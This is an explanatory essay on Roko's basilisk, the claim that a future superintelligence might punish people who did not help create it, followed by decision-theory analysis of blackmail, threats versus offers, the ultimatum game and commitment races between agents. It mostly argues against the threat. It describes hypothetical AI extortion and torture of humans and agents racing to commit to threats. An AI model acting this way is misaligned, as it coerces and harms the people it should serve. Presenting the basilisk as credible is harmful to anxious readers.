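On 23 July 2010, LessWrong user Roko posted an essay titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted it, but a LessWrong page about the episode quotes its central passage. Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He suggested that such an AI might have precommitted to punish people who knew about threats to human survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would increase donations and so make a good future more likely. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

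Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, points out that Roko's essay argued that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Many later accounts instead describe the essay as an attempt to raise money for AI research. When one commenter objected that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to Yudkowsky's institute rather than donations, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob.

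Yudkowsky replied on 24 July. He called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think in detail about distant superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out its threat. He added that he was not sure even he knew enough to think about them in that much detail. He then banned the subject from the forum for several years. The ban convinced many outsiders that LessWrong's users believed the argument, although most users who commented had rejected it.

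Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right. He had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit in spreading the idea. According to quotations in RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he put the probability that a benevolent AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero, and called the deletion "a huge mistake". Roko came to regret the post, according to IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*.

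### The argument in five premises

LessWrong reconstructs the argument with an agent named Alice and a later agent named Bob. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice has an exact copy of his source code and is certain that he will one day exist, so she knows what he will do. It seems that she has to leave him the money, although he has never contacted her.

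For a future AI to be in Bob's position, and people today in Alice's, five things have to be true:

1. The AI would gain from having existed sooner.
2. It would carry out a threat after the people it threatened had already made their choices.
3. People today can model it well enough for their choices to depend on its real policy.
4. They would give in.
5. No other policy would serve the AI better.

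### Would the AI gain from having existed sooner?

An AI with almost any goal has some reason to prefer a history in which it started work earlier. This premise concerns the preferences of an AI that exists. Some critics object that an AI that does not exist cannot want anything, which is true but does not contradict the premise.

Roko imagined a benevolent AI that could have prevented deaths during every month its creation was delayed. But a benevolent AI would also care about the people it punished. Suppose that 9 in every 1,000 people who hear of the AI would help it anyway, and that the threat raises this to 10. The AI would then have to punish 990 people to get one extra helper, so it would gain only if that person's help were worth more than all their suffering. Yudkowsky adds that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that followed those values would not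 use them.

This is a good answer to Roko's original version. Later versions assume an AI that is indifferent to people instead of a benevolent one, and for such an AI the premise is plausible. But the AI still gains only from help that brings it into existence, and a person who speeds up AI research in general may be helping a rival.

### Would it punish when punishing changes nothing?

The most common rebuttal is that an AI that already exists cannot change the past, so punishing people would only waste resources. Several LessWrong users made this argument in 2010, and it is correct for an AI that follows CDT.

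The objection that a future AI would have no incentive to follow through on its threat does not rule out punishment by a timeless agent, which will carry out a costly punishment if the policy is worth having. On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky called this lack of incentive the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, but noted that people who reject causal decision theory's advice in the prisoner's dilemma are implicitly questioning this obstacle too.

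A CDT agent that can rewrite itself would not become a threat to people in the past either. A rewrite cannot influence them, just as it could not influence Ada, who relied on an old copy of the program's code, so the AI would gain nothing by adopting a rule to punish them. A superintelligence that learns of a timeless theory need not switch to it, though some worried readers expect it to. An agent can understand a theory without following it, and CDT gives it no reason to apply the new theory to choices that people made before the switch.

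Another problem with Roko's argument is that it relies on TDT. An AI that followed the 2010 version of TDT would probably treat its own existence, and each person's failure to help, as settled. It would then have no more reason to punish than a CDT agent has. An AI would have the motive Roko described only if it ranked its policies as if it did not yet know whether it would exist.

Nobody knows which decision theory a future superintelligence would follow, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the basilisk only because punishment cannot change the past.

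### Can anyone today tell what the AI would do?

The argument fails here. As with any retroactive punishment, the AI gains only if people are more likely to help when it will actually punish them for not helping than when it will not.

If 50 of 100 possible AIs would punish people who did not help and the other 50 would not, someone who could read and understand their code would fear only the 50 that punish. Someone who has only read about Roko's post cannot tell them apart. She may be terrified or indifferent, but she would feel the same whichever AI people eventually built, because the post would be the same. Since her fear does not depend on what the AI will do, the AI gains nothing by carrying out the punishment.

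The invented figures below show how this affects the AI's payoff. One person's help adds 1,000 to the payoff, and punishing someone subtracts only 1, since punishment might take a superintelligence little effort.

| Person | Chance she helps if the AI punishes | Chance she helps if it does not | AI's payoff if it punishes | AI's payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read the AI and gives in | 90% | 1% | 899.90 | 10 |
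| Is frightened whatever the AI's policy is | 50% | 50% | 499.50 | 500 |
| Is unmoved whatever the AI's policy is | 1% | 1% | 9.01 | 10 |
| Can read the AI and always refuses | 0% | 0% | −1 | 0 |

The AI has a reason to punish someone only if that person can read it and would give in to the threat, and no such person exists today. Even though the frightened person helps half the time, the AI does slightly better by not punishing her.

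Because the AI would lose so little by punishing, though, even a slight dependence of people's choices on its policy would change the result. If the frightened person were just 0.05 percentage points more likely to help a punishing AI than a harmless one, the AI would break even by punishing her. So for the result to hold, people's choices must not depend on the AI's policy at all, or must be as likely to depend on it in the wrong direction as in the right one. It is not enough that people would model the AI badly. The stricter condition seems to be met, because nobody has written the AI's code or knows its goals, and no evidence about its policy has reached anyone. People who study the same arguments reach opposite beliefs about what it would do, which suggests that the beliefs come from the people and not from the AI.

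Yudkowsky's 2014 statement relies mainly on this objection. As far as he could see, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a target even if they tried. He also pointed out that a blackmailing AI would most like people to believe its threat without using any resources to carry it out. To rule out a bluff, the target would need to know the AI very well. Two AIs that both wanted to cooperate might learn that much about each other, but a person has no reason to make that effort just to give a blackmailer a motive to carry out its threat.

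Raemon (2023) says in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count as modelling it. Raemon would want a brain at least the size of a planet before trying to simulate an AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes at length, thinks that agents would not need to simulate each other. Two of them could reach an agreement by writing short proofs about each other, using results such as Payor's lemma. Let x stand for "both agents keep their side of the deal", and □x for "there is a proof of x". Suppose that the agents' design guarantees the following:

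□(□x → x) → x

In words, the agents keep the deal if there is a proof that a proof of x would lead them to keep it, where x is the statement that they keep the deal. Suppose there is a proof of x. A proof of x also yields a proof of the weaker statement □x → x, so □(□x → x) is true, and the agents' design then gives x. This reasoning is itself a proof of □x → x, so □(□x → x) is true without assuming that x is provable, and x follows.

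If Critch is right, an agent would not need vast computing power to make such a deal. But it would need to know how the other agent works, because the proof starts from a fact about the design of both. Nobody can state such a fact about an AI that does not exist yet. People do not reliably act on proofs either, so the AI could not prove much about them.

### Would people give in?

A policy of threatening someone who will refuse whatever happens gains the threatener nothing, as the last row of the table shows. In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky described what he considered the obvious equilibrium, in which people accept any deal across time that benefits both sides and ignore all attempts at blackmail. The case for refusing threats from good predictors applies here, and, unusually, the person loses nothing by refusing, since she can go on with her life.

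The AI comes after the person deciding whether to help build it, so her choice can cause it to punish her or leave her alone. If she were certain that it would punish her for not helping, and punishment would be worse for her than helping, CDT would tell her to help. A causal reasoner can refuse because she has no good grounds for believing in the threat. A timeless reasoner has a further reason to refuse, because she takes into account that the AI would have no use for the threat if people like her ignored it. David Auerbach therefore had the role of decision theory nearly backwards when he wrote in the magazine Slate in 2014 that the basilisk was no threat to anyone who did not accept the theories behind it.

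Yudkowsky has also said that, under the decision theories he helped to develop, rational agents ignore blackmail. That claim is too general, since an FDT agent pays a blackmailer who often fails to recognise people who would refuse. LessWrong also recommends never giving in, but says that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, or shown which situations would make timeless agents vulnerable to it. The case against the basilisk does not depend on such a proof, because an AI whose policy people cannot detect gains nothing by threatening even people who would give in.

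The argument for refusing does not require someone to have resolved to refuse before she heard of the idea, though some readers fear that it does and that it is now too late. Someone who never acts on the threat has refused it, however anxious she felt. Even if she did something out of fear, that does not give the AI a motive to punish her, because her fear did not depend on its policy.

A threat that people believed might also backfire, as the commenter who mentioned pitchforks pointed out. People could all avoid punishment by making sure that nobody built the AI. Each person would have a selfish reason to help only if she expected enough others to build it anyway and make it punish people, which is a strange thing for a large group to agree on. If the threat drove away the 1% who would have helped without it, the AI would lose their help and also spend resources on punishment.

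### Would another policy serve the AI better?

Even an AI that wanted people to fear punishment would not need to punish anyone. People cannot read its policy, so a bluff would get it the same amount of help without using any resources on punishment. Punishing could be its best policy only if people could model the AI well enough to tell whether it was bluffing.

The AI could also promise to reward helpers. Unlike the threat, this would give nobody a motive to stop it, but it would have little effect on what people do today because they could not check the promise any better than they can check the threat.

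Other powerful agents might make punishing people less worthwhile for the AI. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a benevolent AI could cancel whatever a blackmailer had gained from people who gave in. Critch expects that if distant superintelligences deal with each other at all, there will be many of them, with norms about what they tolerate. He thinks many of these norms would resemble ordinary human morality. An AI that tortured people might then lose opportunities to trade with the rest. This is speculation, and some critics reply that superintelligences might protect only each other, much as people make agreements among themselves and leave farm animals out. It adds only a weak reason to doubt that punishing people would be the AI's best policy.

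### AIs with opposite demands

A person who takes the threat seriously also has to consider AIs that might punish her for other choices. One AI might punish people who did not help it. A rival might punish people who did help the first AI, because that help made the rival less likely to exist. Another might punish anyone who gives in to threats.

Suppose she thinks the first AI will be built with probability p and the rival with probability r, and either would do her harm H if it punished her. Helping the first AI lowers her expected harm by (p − r)H. She gains nothing if p and r are equal, and she raises her expected harm if r is larger.

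People who remain worried reply that the probabilities need not be equal. They say that an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to exist, and that Roko's version is the best known. They add that these AIs would all come from this planet, probably within decades, which narrows the range of possible goals.

The first of these replies does not help, because the rival AI wants to exist just as much. A person cannot use that desire to decide which AI to help, and she can rarely know which one her work makes more likely. Roko's story is famous on the internet, but its fame has little influence on which AI anyone builds or what that AI wants. The claim about a narrower range is fair, but that range could still contain several AIs with conflicting demands.

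Some worried readers suggest that all possible AIs might agree on a common demand, such as "help to bring some AI into existence". But the AIs might equally agree never to extort anybody, and some of them might care about human beings. The objection from opposite demands shows that nobody has given a good reason to think that helping would make a person safer, but it does not prove that the probabilities cancel exactly. On its own, it would be a weak defence if H were enormous, since even a tiny difference between p and r would seem to matter.

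The same problem arises in Pascal's wager. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, a believer loses little if there is no God, while a disbeliever who is wrong faces eternal damnation. The traditional reply is that there could be many gods with conflicting demands. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises him an astronomically large reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that, on a simple calculation of expected utility, he should hand the wallet over. However, he should also consider that the stranger might punish him for his gullibility. People who still fear the basilisk object that a superintelligent AI is far more likely to exist than a magical mugger. That may be so, but it is unlikely that the AI would punish them and that they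 could prevent it by helping. The wager also differs in that God's existence does not depend on whether people bet on it, whereas the AI has a motive to threaten people only if they would give in. Singler (2018), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats the comparison as a subject for the study of religion and presents such thought experiments as a form of "implicit religion".

### Why some people still worry

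A small minority on LessWrong think the argument may still work on some people. Their best reason is that a person might not need a detailed model of the AI. They say nearly all of a superintelligence's mind would be irrelevant to this decision, and the relevant part could be a short piece of reasoning that a human can follow. The same reasoning would then determine both what the person expects and what the AI does.

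But the AI would weigh that short piece of reasoning against everything else it knew, including objections that no human has thought of. It could understand the argument and still reject it. The minority answer that in that case the person was wrong to find the argument sound. They are right, and this is by far the most likely situation. Someone who finds the argument convincing has learned how she reasons but nothing about whether the AI would agree.

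The minority also cite people who stay frightened even after reading all the rebuttals as evidence that the threat can succeed. These cases show that the story can frighten people, but the AI still has no reason to punish the frightened person in the table, who helps half the time.

They also say that critics have never agreed on a single decisive rebuttal. But Roko's argument depends on all five premises, so one false premise defeats it, and critics can disagree about which premise is weakest without supporting any of them. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he knew of other obstacles that he would not describe, and some readers suspect that he was only trying to reassure people. The objections above do not rely on those obstacles.

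The user who started the LessWrong discussion *is acausal extortion possible* suggests another variant, in which a blackmailer runs so many simulations of a person that she cannot tell whether she is in one. Another user replies that it would be very hard to know enough to make such a threat. The simulations also do not change the AI's motive, because a simulated person who helps to build a simulated AI does not make the real one exist any sooner. The real person still cannot know whether the AI will run the simulations. The possibility that she is simulated gives her a selfish reason to care about what happens in the simulations, but it does not make her choice depend on the AI's policy.

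Even if a one-in-a-thousand chance of such great harm is too high, she would need a reason to think that helping would lower it, and the argument does not provide one. Helping could also do harm, because a person who rushed the development of a powerful AI out of fear, or held back work on making it safe, would make it more likely that the AI harmed people for reasons unrelated to threats.

Raemon reports that LessWrong's moderators hear from a new worried user about once a month, and that further explanation rarely satisfies these users. They ask about one more special case, and the search for certainty keeps them anxious. Raemon suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends, and one or two long conversations with a friend who agrees to take the question seriously. For intrusive and persistent thoughts, Raemon recommends a therapist, or a psychiatrist who can check for anxiety or depression.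 Raemon says these suggestions are guesses. Raemon also knows roughly 100 people who take the theory of acausal trade seriously and are not worried about acausal threats.

One commenter under Raemon's post agrees that such threats probably do not work between AIs and humans, but worries about what will happen once advanced AIs exist. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, or prove things about each other's behaviour, in ways that people cannot. An inability to model the threatener would then no longer protect either AI, and their safety would depend on how each responded to threats.

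## What separates a threat from an offer?

An agent that refuses every threat but still accepts good deals has to tell threats from offers, and it cannot do so from the payoffs alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

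In another version of the story, Bob's $10,000 is on a sinking boat, and Alice has $9,500. She came to the harbour only to find people who will pay for her help, and she offers to fetch the money for $1,000. Bob's insurer will pay her another $500 if she saves the money. The table is correct for both the button story and this one.

| | Bob ends with | Alice ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $9,000 | $11,000 |
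| Bob refuses, and Alice does as she said | $0 | $9,500 |

Alice punishes Bob for refusing in the button case and rewards him for paying in the boat case. Even her temptation to break her word is the same in both. After a refusal, she would be $500 better off leaving the button alone in the first case, or fetching the money for the insurer's fee in the second.

### Baselines

The usual way to separate the cases is to compare each with a baseline, which is what would have happened if Alice had not tried to influence Bob. Bob would have kept $10,000 if Alice had not made the button demand, so paying leaves him worse off. In the harbour case, he would have lost everything if Alice had not visited, so paying leaves him $9,000 better off.

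The baseline is not in the table, so Bob has to work it out from other facts, which he may not know. If Alice would have been at the harbour anyway and would have fetched the money for the insurer's fee alone, her offer to help is really a threat not to help, because Bob would have kept his $10,000 without paying her.

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong defines extortion relative to a baseline. The victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and leave the victim worse off than the baseline. Carrying out the threat must leave both worse off than the baseline, and the extorter worse off than if she let the matter drop. The button example meets all these conditions, but the boat example doesn't, because Bob gains by surrendering. A trader who threatens to walk away from a deal isn't an extorter either, because walking away only returns the other side to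 the baseline.

Philosophers have debated baselines for longer, and Kiener's *Coercion* traces that debate largely to Robert Nozick's 1969 article of the same title. Nozick distinguished two baselines, what would normally be expected to happen and what morality requires. In his best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, and one day says that he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

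*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes another of Nozick's cases, in which the expected baseline matters more. A drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. Morality requires the supplier to sell no drugs, but the addict would rather have the usual deal than no drugs, and Nozick counts the new demand as a threat. But comparing a proposal with past practice can give odd results. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a less attractive offer.

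Nozick's test was meant to identify when a person is coerced, but a coerced person may have excellent reasons to give in. The test is therefore a poor guide for an agent that refuses whatever counts as a threat, as three cases show.

| Proposal | Compared with what would have happened | Compared with what should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A driver will rescue a dying agent for $1,000 | Offer | Threat, if she ought to rescue it for nothing |
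| A blackmailer will publish a secret unless the agent pays | Threat | Threat, unless she may rightly publish it |
| A state will fine a factory that pollutes | Threat | No threat, if the factory has no right to pollute |

The dying agent would prefer a free rescue, so if morality requires one, Nozick's test makes the driver's proposal a threat, and an agent that refuses all threats dies in the desert. Using the expected baseline avoids this, but then the same agent would defy the pollution law. Few people want that result, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, it seems that no society could function without some authorised coercion.

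Blackmail is a problem for the moral baseline because the blackmailer may be free to reveal the secret. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, so some philosophers add a condition under which the threat is wrong because the reporting has no proper connection with the demand. Armstrong's example is a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. If he took the pictures in order to sell them to the couple, this is blackmail. If the couple happened to be in the background of another shot, he could say that he is charging for suppressing a picture he would otherwise have used. But he might work near popular meeting places because photographers who work elsewhere go out of business, and then it is hard to say what he would have done otherwise.

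### One calculation for the driver and the blackmailer

An FDT agent doesn't need to settle any of this if it knows how the other party's behaviour depends on its policy. It chose to pay the driver and refuse an accurate blackmailer just by comparing a policy of paying with a policy of refusing.

Suppose a filter would cost the factory $300 and the fine for polluting is $500. A state that fines every polluter will not exempt this factory for refusing to comply, so an FDT agent running the factory buys the filter. If officials could foresee which factories would defy the law and chose not to fine most of them, the agent might do better to pollute. With these figures, it would pollute if a policy of defiance carried less than a 60% chance of a fine. An agent that cares about clean air would also count the harm from pollution.

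One could still call a proposal an offer if the agent gains by being predictably willing to accept it, and a threat if the agent gains by being predictably unwilling. By that definition, the driver makes an offer and the accurate blackmailer makes a threat, which matches ordinary speech. But the agent has to work out whether being predictably willing benefits it before it can apply either label, so the labels cannot help it decide.

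This method also covers people who tamper with the baseline. According to Kiener, the philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it keeps the other from something better. For example, an employer might offer a worker a badly paid job while blocking the worker's search for another. Similarly, a driver might have drained the agent's fuel tank the night before to sell it a rescue. Once the agent is stranded, her proposal looks exactly like an honest driver's. But if she drained the tank only because she predicted that the agent would pay, an FDT agent that knows this has a reason to refuse her, even though it pays honest drivers.

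### When neither side's response is fixed

The calculation assumed that the driver's price was fixed at $1,000. With the stakes and accuracy used earlier for this case, the agent would do better paying anything up to almost $990,000 than being left behind. A driver who knows this has good reason to ask for nearly that much. If the agent would predictably refuse to pay more than $1,000, and she would rather have $1,000 than nothing, she will ask for $1,000. But if she would predictably refuse anything under $900,000, the agent's refusal to pay more than $1,000 gets it killed. The driver's best price and the agent's best policy depend on each other, so neither party can treat the other's behaviour as given.

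The rescue is still an offer compared with death in the desert. The agent now needs to know whether it should resist the price, which is much like asking whether the proposal is a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because in both, the parties settle on a payment that leaves each better off than in the worst case.

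People who bargain also disagree about the baseline. In the Cuban missile crisis, Armstrong says, the Americans assumed there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States did in Turkey. Likewise, a union may treat current pay as the default, while managers in a declining industry treat profitability as the default and expect pay to fall. Armstrong thinks agreeing on some default matters more than picking exactly the right one, since the parties can adjust their plans once they know it.

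In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong finds a practical difference between extortion and hard bargaining in how other people react. An extorter with many victims can profit from a reputation for carrying out threats, like a chain store that starts price wars to frighten off later rivals. Someone known for wrecking business deals to get better terms gains much less, because future partners can stay away. That makes it easier to hold out against a hard bargainer than against an extorter. Armstrong considers the two essentially the same when two superpowers face only each other, with no audience of equals and no clear default.

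### The ultimatum game

Economists use the ultimatum game to study the problem of dividing a gain. An experimenter provides $10. A proposer suggests how to split it, and a responder accepts or refuses. They play only once, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares how responders that follow different decision theories play the game. A CDT responder accepts $1 because $1 is better than nothing, and so does an EDT responder, who has already seen the offer. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a collective name for TDT, UDT, FDT and similar theories. If a CDT proposer can perfectly predict an updateless LDT responder, the responder does best by refusing anything under $9, so the proposer offers $9.

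This doesn't work when both agents follow LDT, since each could make an extreme demand and wait for the other to yield. Yudkowsky says nobody has derived a formal solution for two such agents, but he suggests an informal one. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If it accepts any lower offer, a proposer who predicts this will offer less. If it refuses every lower offer, it will get nothing from a proposer who believes $4.99 is fair. So the responder accepts low offers with a probability that leaves the proposer nothing to gain by making them.

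If the proposer keeps $8, accepting with probability 5/8 would give the proposer 5/8 × $8 = $5 on average, the same as a fair split. The responder should therefore accept slightly less often than that. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives the chance of accepting an offer of q dollars, for q below 5, as

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The exponent of 1.01 brings the probability just below the break-even point. The table compares this rule with acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from an experiment with human subjects.

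| Offer | Chance of acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Share of people who accept | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers far more harshly than the rule prescribes. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense in a population where some responders are too easy to exploit. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while a few accept it with probability 90%, which gives $6.30. If more than one in 14 responders is lenient, a proposer who cannot tell them apart does better by offering $3 than $5. The other responders would have to refuse more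 often to prevent this.

People are also much more likely to accept $2 when the experimenter has forbidden larger offers. This fits the idea that responders care whether the proposer could have chosen otherwise, and a simple dislike of unequal splits would not explain it. It is weak evidence that people follow anything like LDT, because there are other explanations. *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, by Akdeniz and van Veelen, reviews evolutionary models of why people reject unfair offers.

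### The cost of disagreeing about fairness

Probabilistic refusal wastes money whenever the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer thinks $8 for itself is fair and the responder thinks $5 each is fair, 38% of their deals fail, and together they average $6.22 out of a possible $10.

Arbital gives an example with repeated play. Two agents would each earn $6 every three rounds if both always cooperated, and $3 if both always defected. The first agent thinks it fair to defect in every third round, which would give it $7 and the second agent $4. The second agent accepts this arrangement with probability 74% and otherwise always defects. The first agent then averages $5.96 and the second $3.74. Both earn less than the $6 they would get if both always cooperated, and the second agent, which was asked for too much, loses more.

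Yudkowsky accepts some waste because Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution could both avoid all waste and give agents no incentive to lie about what they want. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea to games with many players and gives each player its own "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. Neither version derives what is fair from the theory of rational choice. The $5 in the example comes from the Shapley value, a standard formula that pays each party according to what it adds to the group.

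Any such formula also has to measure gains from some starting point, and the choice of starting point changes how Bob should respond to Alice. With the boat, the deal creates $10,500, counting the insurer's fee, and an even split would have Bob pay Alice $4,750. Her price of $1,000 is generous, so he should always accept. With the button, the two possible outcomes are the same and only the starting point differs. It is now $10,000 each, so there is no gain to divide. If Alice would really press the button after a refusal, she profits from threatening Bob only if he pays more than a third of the time, so he has to pay less often than that to deter her.

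Yudkowsky's rule runs into the same difficulty with a robot that rejects any offer below $9. If somebody built the robot that way to get more money, he thinks a proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, so that its builder gains nothing over a fair split. But a farmer should not turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since nobody set the yield in the hope that the farmer would give in. To apply the rule, the proposer has to know whether the robot would still have rejected offers below $9 if nobody had expected to profit from it.

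## What happens when both sides commit themselves?

If one side commits itself to a demand and the other learns of it and responds, the first side usually gets what it demanded. If each side commits itself without knowing about the other's commitment, both can lose everything. Timeless decision theories do not settle which side should respond to which, and the problem remains even when two programs can read each other's code.

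### The blackmailer who threatens everyone

If the mechanical blackmailer stops predicting and starts her program against everyone, an FDT agent pays her. The letter now comes whatever the agent's decision function returns, so the agent loses $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing. The blackmailer has good reason to stop predicting only if she is more than about 99.9% sure that a target will pay, because she also loses $1,000,000 whenever one refuses.

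A target might therefore gain by refusing even a blackmailer who threatens everyone. If she predicts the refusal before adopting that policy, she doesn't adopt it, and the target loses nothing. An FDT agent that knows she made such a prediction refuses, because its output affects whether she sends the letter, through her earlier decision. With these stakes, it refuses as long as she would adopt the policy against fewer than one in a thousand targets who refuse.

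The blackmailer might have committed herself without forecasting anything, in which case the agent should pay. Each side does best if the other treats its policy as fixed and adapts to it. FDT can be applied only once someone has drawn a diagram of what depends on what, and two followers of FDT could each draw the other as the one who adapts. Choosing whole policies does not resolve this, because whether "refuse everyone" is better than "pay those who would threaten a refuser anyway" depends on how the blackmailer chose her policy.

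### The Baron and the Countess

*The Blackmail Equation* describes a model of this problem that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair. She can pay him or not, and he can reveal the affair or keep silent. Each cell lists the Baron's payoff first.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

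The Baron moves second, so he has four tactics: always reveal the affair, never reveal it, reveal it only if she pays, and reveal it only if she doesn't. He works out how she would answer each one if she knew it and could not change it. She would pay only in response to the last tactic, which gives him 10. The others give him at most 0, so he blackmails her and she pays. He never has to carry out the threat, so it would work just as well if it also included harm to himself, such as burning down his own palace.

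All this assumes that the Countess treats the Baron's tactic as something she cannot influence, and that he knows she does. The post calls his position a "superior epistemic vantage", and Newcomb's predictor has the same advantage over the agent with the boxes. If the Countess instead commits to never paying and the Baron takes that as given, he gets 0 by staying silent and −100 by revealing, so he stays silent. If each commits to a tactic believing that the other will adapt, they get −100 each. They cannot both have the better position, because each would have to be right that the other will adapt.

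The Countess's brother, an Archduke, could threaten to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair. This protects her if the Baron takes the Archduke's threat as given, but the Baron and the Archduke can then have the same contest.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the first side to precommit wins. One said it does, provided the other side learns of the commitment in time. Another replied that nobody is first, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do, and the agent can only let others know. That is true of two finished programs, but the outcome also depends on what the programmers knew about each other when they wrote them.

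Another suggestion was that the Countess should pay only blackmailers who would threaten even someone certain to refuse, and who did not become that way because it was profitable. The mechanical blackmailer would then gain nothing by starting to threaten everyone, while a natural maniac would still get his money. This is the same distinction as the one between a robot built to reject anything under $9 and a field with a poor yield, and it is just as hard to apply, because the Countess has to know how the Baron came to be the way he is.

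### Threatening a rock

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* quotes Yudkowsky's general argument for refusing to give in to threats. He adds a third move to the prisoner's dilemma, "Nuke", which gives both players −100. A threatener could announce that it will defect, and will play Nuke unless the other player cooperates. It would gain nothing by making this threat to a rock with "defect" written on it. An agent that would give in therefore does worse than the rock, and could improve by behaving like one.

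The post objects that a threatener might nuke the rock anyway, to show its other victims that turning into a rock won't protect them. With the usual payoffs, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The threatener gains 2 from each victim who gives in and loses 101 on each rock it nukes, so nuking a rock is worthwhile only if it makes at least 51 other victims give in.

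This is the chain store's motive for a price war, and it requires an audience of people who give in. If every victim had ignored threats from the start, the threatener would have had no income to protect. But a single newcomer who ignores threats cannot count on being left alone by a threatener with thousands of obedient victims. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding, and this threatener may well be one of them.

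### Dividing 100

A demand game shows the same conflict without any threats. Two agents each demand a share of 100. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

If one agent fixes a demand of 80 and the other learns of it, the other's best reply is to demand 20. If both fix 80, both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to 100 form a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that asked for more would get nothing and one that asked for less would get less.

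Suppose each agent can either commit to demanding 80 before it knows anything about the other, or wait. An agent that waits accepts 20 if the other has committed, and two agents that wait split the 100 evenly.

| | Other waits | Other commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Agent commits to 80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent commits itself with probability q, committing is worth 80(1 − q) and waiting is worth 50(1 − q) + 20q. Committing is better whenever q is below 60%. In a population where exactly 60% commit, the two options are equally good, so nobody has a reason to change. Each agent then averages 32, compared with 50 if everyone waited, and in 36% of meetings both agents commit and get nothing.

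Bigger demands make this worse. If the agents can commit to demanding 99 instead of 80, committing is better until 98% of the population does it. At that point each agent averages about 2, and both agents get nothing in 96% of meetings.

### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences, and do not care how their options came about, will feel pressure to commit themselves as early as they can. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to lose. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at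 once, they crash.

Here, "first" refers to how much each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not to clock time. An agent can yield to a commitment that nobody has made yet if it predicts that commitment and treats it as fixed. In the comments on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), the user jessicata describes an agent that does not update even on the results of its own calculations. It commits itself early in "logical time", meaning after little computation, when it gains by doing so, so that even a predictor with little computing power can tell what it will do.

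This explains why committing before thinking can look attractive. In the demand game, knowing more left the second agent worse off: it got 20 because it learned of the other agent's demand for 80 before it chose. If it had committed to 50 first, and the other agent had foreseen this, the other agent would have asked for only 50. As Kokotajlo points out, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and a real agent has to do so before it has worked out what they all imply. Agents as a group would do better if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each one gains by committing sooner.

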